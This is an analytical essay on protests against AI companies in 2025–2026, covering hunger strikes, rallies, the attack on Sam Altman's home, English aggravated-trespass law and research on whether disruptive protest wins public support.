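Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025. He delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to stop developing frontier AI. Soon afterwards Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men were on strike by the middle of the month. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to make much the same conditional promise to pause that PauseAI demanded five months later at its march with Pull the Plug.

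The London hunger strike ended first. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes (UnHerd, 2026). He said he stopped because his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei never replied, but several national publications covered the three strikers.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him at a table laid with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the strike (*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

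He has set eight conditions and says he will stop if any one of them is met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The easiest for Anthropic to meet would be to put a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone". Another is for the company to halt all its AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Several others are outside its control, including a ratified treaty, emergency action by California or the federal government, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours.

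Callender will also stop if his health falls below limits he has set, or if he finds a better use for his time. These conditions are sensible, but they weaken the threat, because a company that knows a striker will stop before he comes to serious harm can wait. The strikers who have frightened governments were usually willing to die for one or two demands that the government could grant, and few people would want AI campaigners to copy them.

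### Rallies and data centre protests

The biggest protests have been lawful. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic, then marched to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history", according to Futurism. Pictures are no longer a reliable way to check such claims. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described how AI-generated coverage of a protest at Anthropic that month showed a dense crowd around a screaming woman with pink hair.

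Trazzi went from a hunger strike to organising a march, which doesn't fit the common idea that activists escalate from petitions to marches to law-breaking. Reichstadter joined the same march and was back at a company's front door by November.

Protesters gathered outside Downing Street in London on 16 September 2026 to demand tougher controls on advanced AI. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the timing to Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had said days earlier that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. The size of the crowd is unknown.

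PauseAI's rally on 21 November drew about 1,000 people, by its own count. The rally came about 8.7 months after the February march, so if attendance had kept doubling every seven months, the crowd would have been smaller:

expected attendance = 300 × 2^(8.7 ÷ 7) ≈ 710

The real growth may be greater, since many of the February marchers came for Pull the Plug. However, September's surge in sign-ups may have been a one-off. PauseAI's protests have clearly grown, but two rough counts by organisers aren't enough to show how fast.

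Opponents of data centres also became better coordinated. *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (Hale, 2026) reported on protests across Europe in early November. The number of places, the turnout and any arrests are unclear. These campaigns overlap only partly with protests against AI companies, because many data centres belong to property developers or cloud providers, and because residents may object to a substation without having a view on chatbots.

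### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence needs separate treatment because a firebombing should not be treated as an escalation of displaying a banner. At about 3:40 am on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the metal gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put the fire out and nobody was hurt, according to The Decoder (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day.

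Local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyers said he was having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. The outcome is unclear, so the prosecutors' account of who threw the bottle and why remains an allegation.

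Much of the dispute is about intent. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and a fire at an outside gate could have been meant to frighten someone or damage property. Prosecutors can cite a document they say he wrote, which contained threats against Altman and a statement that someone who advocated killing "must lead by example". Court filings also describe writings that warned of "impending extinction", according to Newsday. If a jury accepts that he wrote these, it will be hard to argue that his opposition to AI did not motivate the attack, whatever his mental health was.

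His connection with PauseAI was slight. The group said he had no role in it but had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). This was probably a December 2025 message saying it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, and PauseAI removed him after the attack.

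The moderator seems to have had no other reasonable option. Someone urging people to write to their MPs might say the same thing.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, said violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation" (Fortune, 2026). There is no evidence that any campaign group planned or encouraged the attack, and Pull the Plug has no known connection with it.

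Police had already warned in late 2025 that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, might be a threat to OpenAI, though the warning doesn't establish that he meant to attack anyone. He then disappeared, and months later members said they had not seen him since. At a press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn appealed to him on the livestream to get in touch and said they could all learn from past mistakes.

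Some critics, including Techdirt, blame talk of extinction for pushing vulnerable people towards violence. This criticism has some merit. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports non-violent direct action, told Stop AI's press conference that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Most people think force is justified against someone holding a gun to their head, so a listener who took the comparison literally could conclude that force against AI companies is justified, which Krueger rejects.

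But the critics' argument would also apply to anyone who warns the public about a serious danger, because a stranger might react violently to any such warning. The heads of AI companies have issued similar warnings, and Altman once described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us". Campaigners have more reason to be careful about how they describe individuals than to keep quiet about the risk. They can also explain why violence wouldn't achieve its aim. Killing a chief executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its competitors, and it would give governments a good reason to treat every critic of AI as a security threat.

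### The argument over breaking the law

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local on 2 December 2026, is about whether AI safety campaigners are ready for drastic measures. It describes a gap between how urgent they think the problem is and how open they are to such measures. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years does seem to be underreacting if their response is to hold a placard on a Saturday afternoon.

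Supporters of civil disobedience think this gap makes the warnings less believable, because the public may reasonably conclude that campaigners who won't risk a night in jail don't quite mean what they say. Kaufmyn made roughly this case through her own conduct. Before her trial, she said she was willing to accept the consequences and was focused on getting the message out.

The usual reply is that high stakes don't show which tactic works. Suppose a blockade lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average, which would easily justify a trespass conviction. If the blockade instead annoys a few legislators and raises the chance by the same amount, it causes 80 deaths on average. High stakes multiply the harm from a bad tactic as much as the benefit of a good one, and nobody can measure effects anywhere near this small. So the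 argument has to be about how protests change the minds of politicians, employees and voters.

The 2025 hunger strikes caused a similar argument among people who shared the strikers' fears. Some complained that the strikers had no clear explanation of how fasting would change a company's decisions, and worried that praise would encourage others to hurt themselves. Others thought the critics were far too quick to assume that hunger strikes don't work. They considered getting ordinary people to talk about extinction a good enough reason to strike.

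Personal ties to AI companies may also explain some of the caution. In San Francisco, AI safety campaigners and the staff of AI companies often know one another. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) complained that the Ban RSI rally was "way too friendly to Anthropic", though he otherwise found it encouraging. Some signs were inside jokes. On another, protesters reminded Anthropic that it had said it wouldn't push the frontier, as if the company were an ally who had let them down. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that he meant only recursive self-improvement.

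Tadepalli thought this would look like a family squabble to a reporter. That is a fair criticism if the rally was aimed at the public. If it was aimed at Anthropic's employees, some of whom share the protesters' worries and could press the company from inside, friendliness was probably a better way to win them over than chaining the doors.

A third view is that the movement needs both lawful and disruptive groups. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, named "strategic and tactical diversity" as a lesson from climate campaigning. In practice this seems to require separate organisations. Stop AI's founders had to leave PauseAI, which is why PauseAI can truthfully tell MPs that it obeys the law. Pull the Plug has tried both approaches under one name, holding a lawful march in February and disrupting a dinner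 in October.

### More, larger or more disruptive?

The evidence that protests against AI companies have become larger, at least in London, is stronger than the evidence that they have become more frequent or more disruptive. PauseAI's British branch went from two people at its first protest to about 1,000 in a little over three years, but protests can grow without becoming more disruptive.

They have probably become more frequent too, but that is harder to establish. It is unclear whether anyone has counted protests against AI companies systematically, and a list of incidents from the news can't distinguish more protest from more coverage:

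reported protests = actual protests × share that journalists report

If there are 40 protests a year and journalists report 10% of them, a search of news reports finds four. If interest in AI grows and journalists report 30%, the search finds 12, even though the protests haven't changed. Coverage does vary this much. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, which about 20 members attended. Journalists were far more likely to notice a protest outside Anthropic on the day of a record share sale.

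A proper count would use the same sources every year and record each protest's date, place, turnout, tactic and arrests. Researchers already do this for protests in general, so someone could extract the ones about AI. Court records would be a useful check because they include trespass charges from protests that no journalist covered. But they would miss protests like the one in Berlin, where security staff just led people out.

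The case that protests are becoming more disruptive is the weakest. Two interruptions of Nvidia speakers in one month, by unconnected groups, may be the start of a trend or a coincidence. Stop AI's tactics have barely changed in two years. Its members blocked doors in October 2024 and again in November 2026, with one of the same founders among those arrested. In February 2025 they chained a door shut, which is if anything more disruptive than standing in front of it. Lawful rallies have grown much faster, so the share of protesters who disrupt anything has probably fallen.

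## Is it a crime to disrupt a private dinner in England?

Walking uninvited into a private dinner in England isn't normally a crime, but doing it to stop a speech normally is. An uninvited visitor commits trespass, the civil wrong of being on someone's land or in their building without permission. The host or the venue can sue for damages or ask a court to order the person to stay away, but the police can't arrest someone just for trespassing, except in a few places such as railways and certain government sites.

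A trespasser who also sets out to disrupt a lawful activity commits a crime called aggravated trespass. Parliament created the offence in 1994, largely with hunt saboteurs in mind, and at first it applied only outdoors. According to the annotated text of *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, Section 68* (1994), the repeal of the words "in the open air" took effect in England and Wales on 20 January 2004. Since then, the offence has also covered indoor places such as hotel ballrooms.

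### What prosecutors have to prove

The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Elliott Cuciurean* (2022), a ruling about a protester in a tunnel, sets out four elements of the offence:

- The defendant was trespassing.
- Other people, who were not trespassing, were doing something lawful there or were about to.
- The defendant did something on the land.
- The defendant intended this to obstruct or disrupt the lawful activity, or to intimidate people out of it.

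The disruption doesn't have to succeed. A trespasser who shouts at a speaker intending to stop her commits the offence even if she talks over him. Magistrates try these cases without a jury, and the maximum penalty is three months in prison, a £2,500 fine or both.

An activity counts as lawful if people can do it in that place without committing an offence or trespassing. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two protesters who had occupied a London shop selling cosmetics from an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. They argued that the shop's business was illegal, but the court required a crime closely tied to the selling itself. An activist who objected to Nvidia's chips being in Russian drones would have the same difficulty, because giving an after-dinner speech is legal.

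### Three hypothetical cases

These cases are invented. None is a finding about the October dinner.

If a woman buys a ticket, heckles the executive for a minute and leaves when a steward asks her to, she has probably committed no crime, because she had permission to be there. A prosecutor could argue that her ticket only gave her permission to listen, so she became a trespasser when she started shouting. The Court of Appeal accepted similar reasoning in 1976, when it upheld the burglary conviction of a man who had permission to enter his father's house but not to steal the televisions. But speakers expect some heckling, and the argument would be harsh on someone who left as soon as she was asked.

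The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026) that an owner can withdraw permission to enter at any time, unless the owner has made a contract not to. A paid ticket is a contract, but its terms usually let the organiser remove people who cause trouble. If she refuses to leave, she becomes a trespasser once she has had a reasonable time to go, and she commits aggravated trespass if she then keeps shouting to stop the speech.

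Her earlier heckling probably wouldn't count, since she wasn't yet trespassing. If she just sat quietly in her chair after the steward's request, the case would be weaker, because prosecutors need an act as well as the trespass. Sitting down in front of the lectern so that the speech couldn't restart would be much easier to prosecute.

Finally, suppose six people without tickets slip in through the kitchen, unfurl a banner and chant until the executive gives up. All four elements are probably present. Dressing smartly to blend in, as the climate campaigners did at Windsor, wouldn't give them permission to be there. Saying they thought the room was open to the public wouldn't help them either, because the High Court held in 2022 that prosecutors don't have to prove an intention to trespass.

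Proving that the protesters had no permission should be fairly easy. In March 2025 the High Court ruled on two protests at a dairy in Somerset, where trial judges had wanted better evidence of who owned the land. According to Solicitors Journal's *Court rules on aggravated trespass in climate protest case*, the court held that prosecutors had to prove possession of the land and a lack of permission, but not ownership, and that fences and security measures could help to prove it. At a dinner, a guest list and staff on the door would be similar evidence.

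However, prosecutors would have to prove that each of the six did something disruptive. Being present while others break the law isn't enough, so a seventh person who stood silently at the back might have committed only the civil wrong.

### Does the right to protest protect them?

Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect freedom of expression and peaceful assembly. The state can restrict these rights only if the restriction is proportionate, meaning roughly that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than it needs to. Much of the recent litigation has been about whether a court must assess proportionality for each protester, or whether Parliament can settle it when it defines an offence.

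The UK Supreme Court sided with protesters in *Director of Public Prosecutions (Respondent) v Ziegler & others (Appellants)* (2021). In 2017 the defendants had lain down on one side of a road leading to an arms fair in east London, with their arms locked into boxes, and the police took about 90 minutes to remove them. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing the highway, which is an offence only if the person has no "lawful excuse". The trial judge acquitted them, and the Supreme Court restored the acquittals by a majority. It held that even deliberate obstruction could have a lawful excuse if a conviction would be disproportionate. The protest was peaceful, fairly short and aimed at vehicles going to the fair, and it left part of the road open, all of which counted in the defendants' favour.

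Many people took Ziegler to mean that every protester was entitled to this assessment. Elliott Cuciurean relied on Ziegler after occupying a tunnel on land in Staffordshire needed for the HS2 railway. Removing him and two other protesters cost about £195,000. The trial judge found every element of aggravated trespass proven, but acquitted him because she wasn't sure that a conviction would be proportionate.

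The High Court ordered a conviction. Aggravated trespass has no "lawful excuse" defence, and the court held that the offence's four elements already strike a fair balance, so anyone who meets them can be convicted without a court separately testing that balance. The judges reasoned that property owners have Convention rights too, that protest meant to stop other people's lawful activities is not at the core of the right to protest, and that the right to speak doesn't include a right to choose someone else's property as the place to speak.

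An activist who lies down in the road outside a hotel can therefore ask the court to weigh her rights, but not if she walks into the dining room and stops the speech. The difference is that the public has a right to be on the road. This distinction applies even though blocking a road can inconvenience far more people.

Defence lawyers criticised the ruling. *What does DPP v Cuciurean mean for protestors?*, an article from the barristers' chambers One Pump Court, described it as an attempt to limit Ziegler to its own facts. A European case also helped Cuciurean a little. Judges found that Russia had violated the rights of traders who occupied a market at night, but some of those traders had been paying rent there, so the case is a poor precedent for strangers at a dinner.

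Cuciurean could have asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. He had permission to appeal and the prospect of a quick hearing, but dropped the case, according to the High Court's *Elliott Cuciurean v Crown Prosecution Service* (2024). He received a ten-week suspended sentence, which another court later shortened.

Later rulings have made it hard for protesters to reopen the argument. In December 2022 the UK Supreme Court's *Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, about protests near abortion clinics, rejected the wide reading of *Ziegler*. The court's *R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)* (2026) took the same approach to a terrorism offence. The judges added that any sentence must still be proportionate. For a peaceful interruption of a few minutes by someone with no criminal record, that should usually mean a modest fine or a discharge, not prison.

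### What have newer laws added?

Parliament has passed three large Acts with protest powers since 2022, but most of those powers are for roads, building sites and marches.

| Power | What it covers | Could it apply inside a private dinner? |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance (2022) | Causing serious harm to a section of the public, including serious annoyance or inconvenience | Possibly, but a short interruption is unlikely to be serious enough |
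| Locking on (Public Order Act 2023) | Attaching oneself to a person, object or building in a way that can cause serious disruption | Yes, anywhere except a home |
| Serious disruption prevention orders (2023) | Court orders restricting repeat protest offenders for up to two years | Yes, an order could ban someone from particular events |
| Police conditions on protests (widened in 2022 and 2026) | Limits on the time, place or route of a protest | No, they are for marches and gatherings at least partly in the open air |
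| Hiding one's identity (Crime and Policing Act 2026) | Covering the face in an area the police have designated because of a protest | Probably not |

The most relevant offence added by the 2023 Act is locking on. An activist who glued a hand to the stage would risk six months in prison, twice the maximum for aggravated trespass. She could argue that she had a reasonable excuse, so her Convention rights might count for more than they would on a charge of aggravated trespass. The Act also made it an offence to carry equipment for locking on, such as the glue.

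Public nuisance carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have used it against protesters who sat down on the track during the British Grand Prix at Silverstone, a ticketed event on private land. That protest was plainly dangerous. It would be open to argument whether a hundred invited dinner guests are "a section of the public", and whether losing ten minutes of a speech is serious annoyance.

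The 2026 Act matters more for Pull the Plug's marches than for its dinner protest. Byline Times reports that the Act's main protest measures took effect on 29 June 2026, including a requirement that police consider the "cumulative disruption" from separate protests in the same area. The police could in principle have cited PauseAI's November march to Downing Street when setting conditions for Pull the Plug's December march, though there is no sign that they did.

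### Removal by security staff and injunctions

Most interruptions of this kind end with security staff walking the protesters out. An occupier, or staff acting for the occupier, can use reasonable force to remove a trespasser who has been asked to leave and hasn't. Excessive force is an assault. In June 2019, about 40 Greenpeace activists interrupted the chancellor's speech at a black-tie dinner at the Mansion House in London. Mark Field, a Foreign Office minister, was suspended after he pushed one of them against a pillar and marched her out by the neck.

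Like other members of the public, security guards can generally make a citizen's arrest only for an offence that the Crown Court could try, and aggravated trespass isn't one. As the UK Supreme Court pointed out, even a trespasser has a right not to be imprisoned without lawful authority. Guards who locked protesters in a side room until the police came could therefore be breaking the law. The police can arrest someone they reasonably suspect of aggravated trespass if an arrest is necessary, or the senior officer present can order the trespassers to leave. Refusing to go, or coming back as a trespasser within three months, is a separate offence.

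A company that expects trouble can also ask the High Court for an injunction forbidding named people, or "persons unknown", from entering a site. Anyone who knowingly breaks it can face an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison for contempt of court, compared with a maximum of three months in prison for aggravated trespass. After Ziegler, the government obtained injunctions covering motorways and other major roads.

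An injunction would be of little use to the host of a one-off dinner who had no warning of a protest. It makes more sense for a company that runs a data centre or an annual conference and can show that protesters have come before and are likely to come again.

### Are these laws fair?

The case for making aggravated trespass a crime is fairly strong when the target is a private event. Article 11 covers private meetings, so the guests are exercising freedom of assembly too, and they would have little of it if anyone could end the evening by shouting. A law that let Pull the Plug's activists stop an Nvidia executive's speech would also let Nvidia's supporters stop a Pull the Plug meeting. The group can still hold a placard outside the hotel, publish a reply to the speech or march through London without committing this offence.

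Critics reply that an executive who can address ministers over dinner doesn't need much protection from a few minutes of shouting, and that a placard outside is easy to ignore. These are good reasons to keep sentences light and leave many such incidents to security staff, but weaker reasons to give protesters a right to enter, because courts would then have to decide which causes justified entry.

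The newer laws are harder to defend. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) justifies the new offences by citing a rise in "disruptive and dangerous tactics", such as misusing flares and climbing on war memorials. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that the Act criminalises things that were never crimes before. Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026) notes that two large opposing marches in London on 16 May 2026, before the new powers were in force, were largely peaceful. Two marches don't prove that the police will never need the powers. Still, the duty to consider cumulative disruption is worrying for any campaign that has to protest repeatedly to be heard, and it could make one group's march a reason to restrict another's.

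Overlapping offences also give prosecutors a lot of discretion. In September 2022 six animal rights protesters blocked the entrance to a dairy near Droitwich for about four hours. Prosecutors could have charged them with aggravated trespass, but chose public nuisance, which has a maximum sentence 40 times as long. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ordered their acquittal, because the road was private and the prosecution had relied on a part of the offence that protects only public rights, such as the right to use a highway.

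The judges said that the six protesters could have faced a charge of aggravated trespass, or of public nuisance on a different basis, so the ruling was a narrower victory than the "resounding victory for the right to protest" described by a campaigner quoted by the Good Law Project. But the six had spent nearly four years facing a charge that didn't fit what they had done.

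## Does disruptive protest win or lose public support?

Disruptive protest tends to make people dislike the protesters, but it usually has much less effect on their opinion of the cause. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. People who disagree about whether disruption "works" are therefore often talking about different outcomes: how much attention a protest gets, how people feel about the protesters, whether they support the cause, or whether policy changes.

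Nobody appears to have measured any of these for the London dinner. The best-studied British comparison is Just Stop Oil, a climate group that blocked roads and interrupted sporting events between 2022 and 2025 to demand an end to new oil and gas licences.

### Just Stop Oil's mixed record

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) combined counts of newspaper articles with opinion surveys. Just Stop Oil was extremely good at getting attention. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, which had by then moved away from disruption, held a march in London at least a hundred times the size of any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil's small disruptions still overshadowed it in the newspapers that month.

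Most of the coverage was about the disruption, though. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. Even the Guardian, a sympathetic newspaper, explained the group's demand less often over time. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group clearly stated its demand, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did. When the researchers surveyed 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people (7%) could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample wasn't nationally representative, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

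The group was also very unpopular. In a larger survey, 16% of the public had a favourable view of it. Yet 82% thought climate change was an important issue, and national polls showed that concern about it hardly changed during the campaign.

Opinion on the licences did change. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new ones than opposed it, and by July the reverse was true. Most of the shift came from Conservative voters, while Conservative ministers were defending new licences and calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it started. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments, since so few people knew what the protesters wanted. That is plausible, but ministers used the group's unpopularity to make their case, so the effect of their arguments is hard to separate from the effect of that unpopularity.

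The evidence on policy is the most ambiguous. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil, and both main parties had to take a public position. The Labour government later adopted a ban on new licences, and Just Stop Oil claimed victory. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without the protests.

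Ministers also cited the group when they gave the police more powers. In a 2023 survey, only 29% of the public thought prison was the right punishment for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road. But in a 2024 survey, a majority approved of the long sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had received. Apparently, people can judge a tactic more harshly when an unpopular group uses it.

### Experiments on extreme tactics

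Unlike a case study such as this one, an experiment can show, at least on a small scale, what would have happened without a protest, because researchers decide at random who reads about which protest.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,399 participants, covering several causes, including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In one experiment, some participants read about animal rights activists who marched peacefully, and others read about activists who broke the law, for example by breaking into an animal testing facility. Average support for the movement was 3.07 among those who read about the peaceful march and 2.60 among those who read about the lawbreaking. An even more extreme version did not lower support further, with an average of 2.62.

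Participants who read about extreme tactics tended to judge them immoral, feel less connected to the activists and identify with them less. In five of the six experiments they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their earlier views. Feinberg and colleagues called this a dilemma because the tactics that get a movement noticed also reduce its support. They suggested that a little-known movement might start with more extreme actions and become more moderate later, the opposite order to Pull the Plug's.

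More recent experiments have found less harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported on two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 adults in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics damaged people's opinion of the activists, but Nylund and colleagues found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement or for action on climate change.

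Finding "no evidence" of harm doesn't rule out a small harmful effect. If each of the 511 adults read only one version, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Many real effects in this field are smaller than that.

Having a few eminent researchers at a protest may also do less to change the public's mind than AI campaigners hope. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (2026) describes a large experiment about scientists who protested against oil and gas drilling. Scientists who joined the protests were not detectably less credible than those who only endorsed them, but there was little evidence that their involvement increased support for climate policies or activist groups.

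### Can a disruptive group help a moderate one?

The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by the actions of its more radical ones. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the radicals did. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine sympathetic to protest movements, his figures fit a positive effect. But donations might have risen in those years anyway, because civil rights were constantly in the news.

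*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2020 study. Participants read about one campaign group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. In the experiment on animal rights, the first group either held peaceful marches or used tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood. The scores below show average support, with higher numbers meaning more support.

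| | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the second, moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |

The radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. In the second experiment, on climate groups, the moderates' support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. The moderates' gain in each experiment was about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each column, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

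Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design might favour a positive result, because people who read about two groups within minutes of each other are likely to compare them. Radical tactics also had a clearer effect than radical aims. Pull the Plug combines a disruptive tactic with a fairly moderate demand, while PauseAI combines less disruptive tactics with a more drastic demand. If the result applied to AI, PauseAI could still benefit from the disruption of the dinner.

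Research on a real campaign found similar results. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used a YouGov survey of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% in about two weeks. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth.

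This evidence is useful because the protests and both groups were real. But the study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, and the annual United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time, so other climate news could have caused some of the rise. The study also covered only one moderate group over a short period.

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied a longer period in Germany. They used an AI model to rate how favourable 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments were to Fridays for Future, which holds authorised marches. They tested whether those ratings changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads.

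More coverage of Last Generation over 30 days was associated with more favourable articles about Fridays for Future. Readers' comments became more favourable on left-leaning news sites and less favourable on right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared, and comments on left-leaning sites became less favourable. People who comment on news sites aren't typical of the public (88% of the comments on right-leaning sites were hostile to Fridays for Future), but the study is a good reason to doubt that a gain measured after two weeks will last.

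### How can all these results be true?

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different outcomes. People can dislike Just Stop Oil, think slightly better of Friends of the Earth and be just as worried about climate change as before, all at the same time.

The studies also make different comparisons. Feinberg and colleagues mostly compared extreme protests with peaceful ones, assuming that people hear about both. In practice hardly anyone hears about a small peaceful protest. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a critique of the experiments, argued that a disruptive protest can win less support per person and still win more in total because so many more people see it:

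total change in support = people reached × average change per person

Suppose reports of a march reach 100,000 people and win over five in every 1,000, gaining 500 supporters. Suppose reports of a disruptive protest reach two million and win over only one in every 1,000, gaining 2,000. If the disruption instead puts off one in every 1,000, the same publicity loses 2,000 supporters. So Ozden's argument works only if the average effect on each person is at least slightly positive, and the experiments don't settle whether it is.

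Timing may explain more of the difference. In a typical experiment, people read about an unfamiliar group and respond a minute later, when they are likely to be most annoyed. Surveys of real campaigns include people who have heard about the group for months and got used to it or stopped paying attention. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that most of the negative findings come from experiments with fictional groups, and most of the neutral or positive ones from real groups or settings.

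Surveys can also miss small changes. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support for climate policies* reports three polls that Social Change Lab commissioned in April 2022, around a wave of Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion protests. Each poll surveyed about 2,000 people, so a fall in support of less than about three percentage points could easily be chance. The last poll was on 19 April, less than three weeks after the protests began, and the researchers accepted that they would have missed a later backlash.

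Social Change Lab isn't neutral, either. Its founder, Ozden, had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has also funded disruptive climate groups. Three of the four researchers on the M25 study were from the Lab. The study appeared in a respected journal, and these ties don't make the Lab's findings wrong, but they do make independent work like the German study more valuable.

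### Would protests about AI have the same effects?

People had argued about climate change for decades before Just Stop Oil began campaigning. Most already had an opinion on it, which probably kept the group's unpopularity from hurting the cause. Opinion on AI may be easier to change, in either direction.

Most polls show that people in Britain are wary of AI. In a 2026 King's College London poll, 24% called AI positive for humanity and 39% disagreed, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports that attitudes had become more negative over three years, based on a survey of 2,055 adults in June. Of those adults, 42% deliberately limited their AI use, mostly because of worries about privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*.

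People can be wary of AI without wanting more regulation, so the wording of survey questions matters. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI being used, up from 62% two years earlier. This was the most popular answer, but the question didn't ask whether people would accept slower growth or more expensive services in return. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an online essay by a technology founder, reports that 89% want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, but it doesn't name the pollster or give the question. Few people will object to a regulator with "real" powers if the question doesn't mention any drawbacks.

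Two reports from 2026 disagree about how firm these opinions are. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on a YouGov survey and focus groups, says the public "has already made up its mind on AI" and overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026), based on a survey of 2,004 adults and a poll of 102 MPs, concludes that opinion "has yet to settle". Both reports advise readers on how to win the argument about AI. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone can want more regulation without having thought much about it, and then change their mind when a politician they trust says it will lead to job losses. Opinion on oil licences reversed within two months in 2023, even though people had probably been thinking about energy policy for longer than about AI.

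Views on AI also follow party lines less closely. NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), part of the British Social Attitudes survey, found that digital skills and income may influence views on regulation more than left-right politics does. So the split between left-leaning and right-leaning readers in Germany might not appear in a British argument about AI, at least until a main party adopts the issue.

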